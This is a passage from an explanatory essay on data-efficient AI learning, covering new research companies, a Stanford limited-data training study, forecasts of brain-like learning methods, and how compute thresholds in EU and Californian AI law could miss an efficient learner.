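LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds world models that learn from video and other sensory data. The company raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which focuses on reinforcement learning. He led the work on AlphaGo and wrote a 2025 essay with Sutton on learning from experience. Sutskever's company also works on learning that generalises better, but it publishes almost nothing.

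Konwoo Kim and his colleagues at Stanford published clearer results in 2025. They tested how well a language model can do with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on computation. Repeating the text many times normally makes a network memorise it, which the team prevented by penalising large connection strengths about thirty times more heavily than usual. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to do as well. They then trained a single network, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging.

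This gain is real but small compared with the gap between language models and children, and it came from more computation rather than anything learned from infants. The Zero-shot World Model of Aw and colleagues is still the best evidence that a new learning task can help a model learn much more from a child's own video. Meta is also looking for methods that connect words with what a child sees, through its contest with Stanford, the École Normale Supérieure and the University of Tokyo. If such methods work, robots may benefit most, because the internet holds trillions of words but no comparable record of how it feels to handle objects.

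### What would efficient learning change?

A more data-efficient method would weaken forecasts that AI progress will slow as public text runs out. If developers wanted three times as much text each year, a tenfold gain in data efficiency would postpone a shortage by about two years. A gain large enough to match a child's efficiency would remove the shortage. Such a gain would also make the computation in a human lifetime a more useful guide to when AI could match people, although AI developers have already exceeded the central estimate of that computation.

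Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, made a more alarming forecast in 2025. He expects researchers to eventually find a fairly simple learning method, similar to the one in the human cortex, that needs far less computation than today's language models. A small group could then build a very powerful system with little warning. His forecast depends on such a method existing and being simple, and neither is established. If he's right, steady progress in language models would be a poor guide to when a system like that will arrive.

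Laws that use training computation as a threshold might also fail to cover a machine that learned as efficiently as a child. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at $10^{26}$. By the central estimate, a child's brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations by age ten. A machine that learned as efficiently could therefore use less than a thirtieth of the computation needed to reach the European threshold and less than a three-hundredth of that needed to reach the Californian one.

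But using less data doesn't always mean using less computation. The Stanford team needed less data because it used more computation on each word, and a large model trained the same way could still cross the threshold. A capable model would stay below the threshold only if its training method also reduced computation. In a 2024 paper, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relation between computation and risk already changes too much for a fixed threshold to work well.

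Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that greater efficiency lets more people build a model of a given ability, but also lets the companies with the most computing power build more capable models. Those companies would therefore probably reach dangerous abilities first, which would give governments some time to prepare before others catch up. This argument is stronger if the big companies learn of a more efficient method early than if a small group finds it and keeps it secret.

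The European law already allows for some of this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and can change the threshold. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what a model can do. Heim and Leonie Koessler point out that computation has one advantage over such tests because a developer can estimate it before training begins. They recommend using it as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination. That filter could miss a highly efficient learner, so regulators would need another way to find out that it exists.
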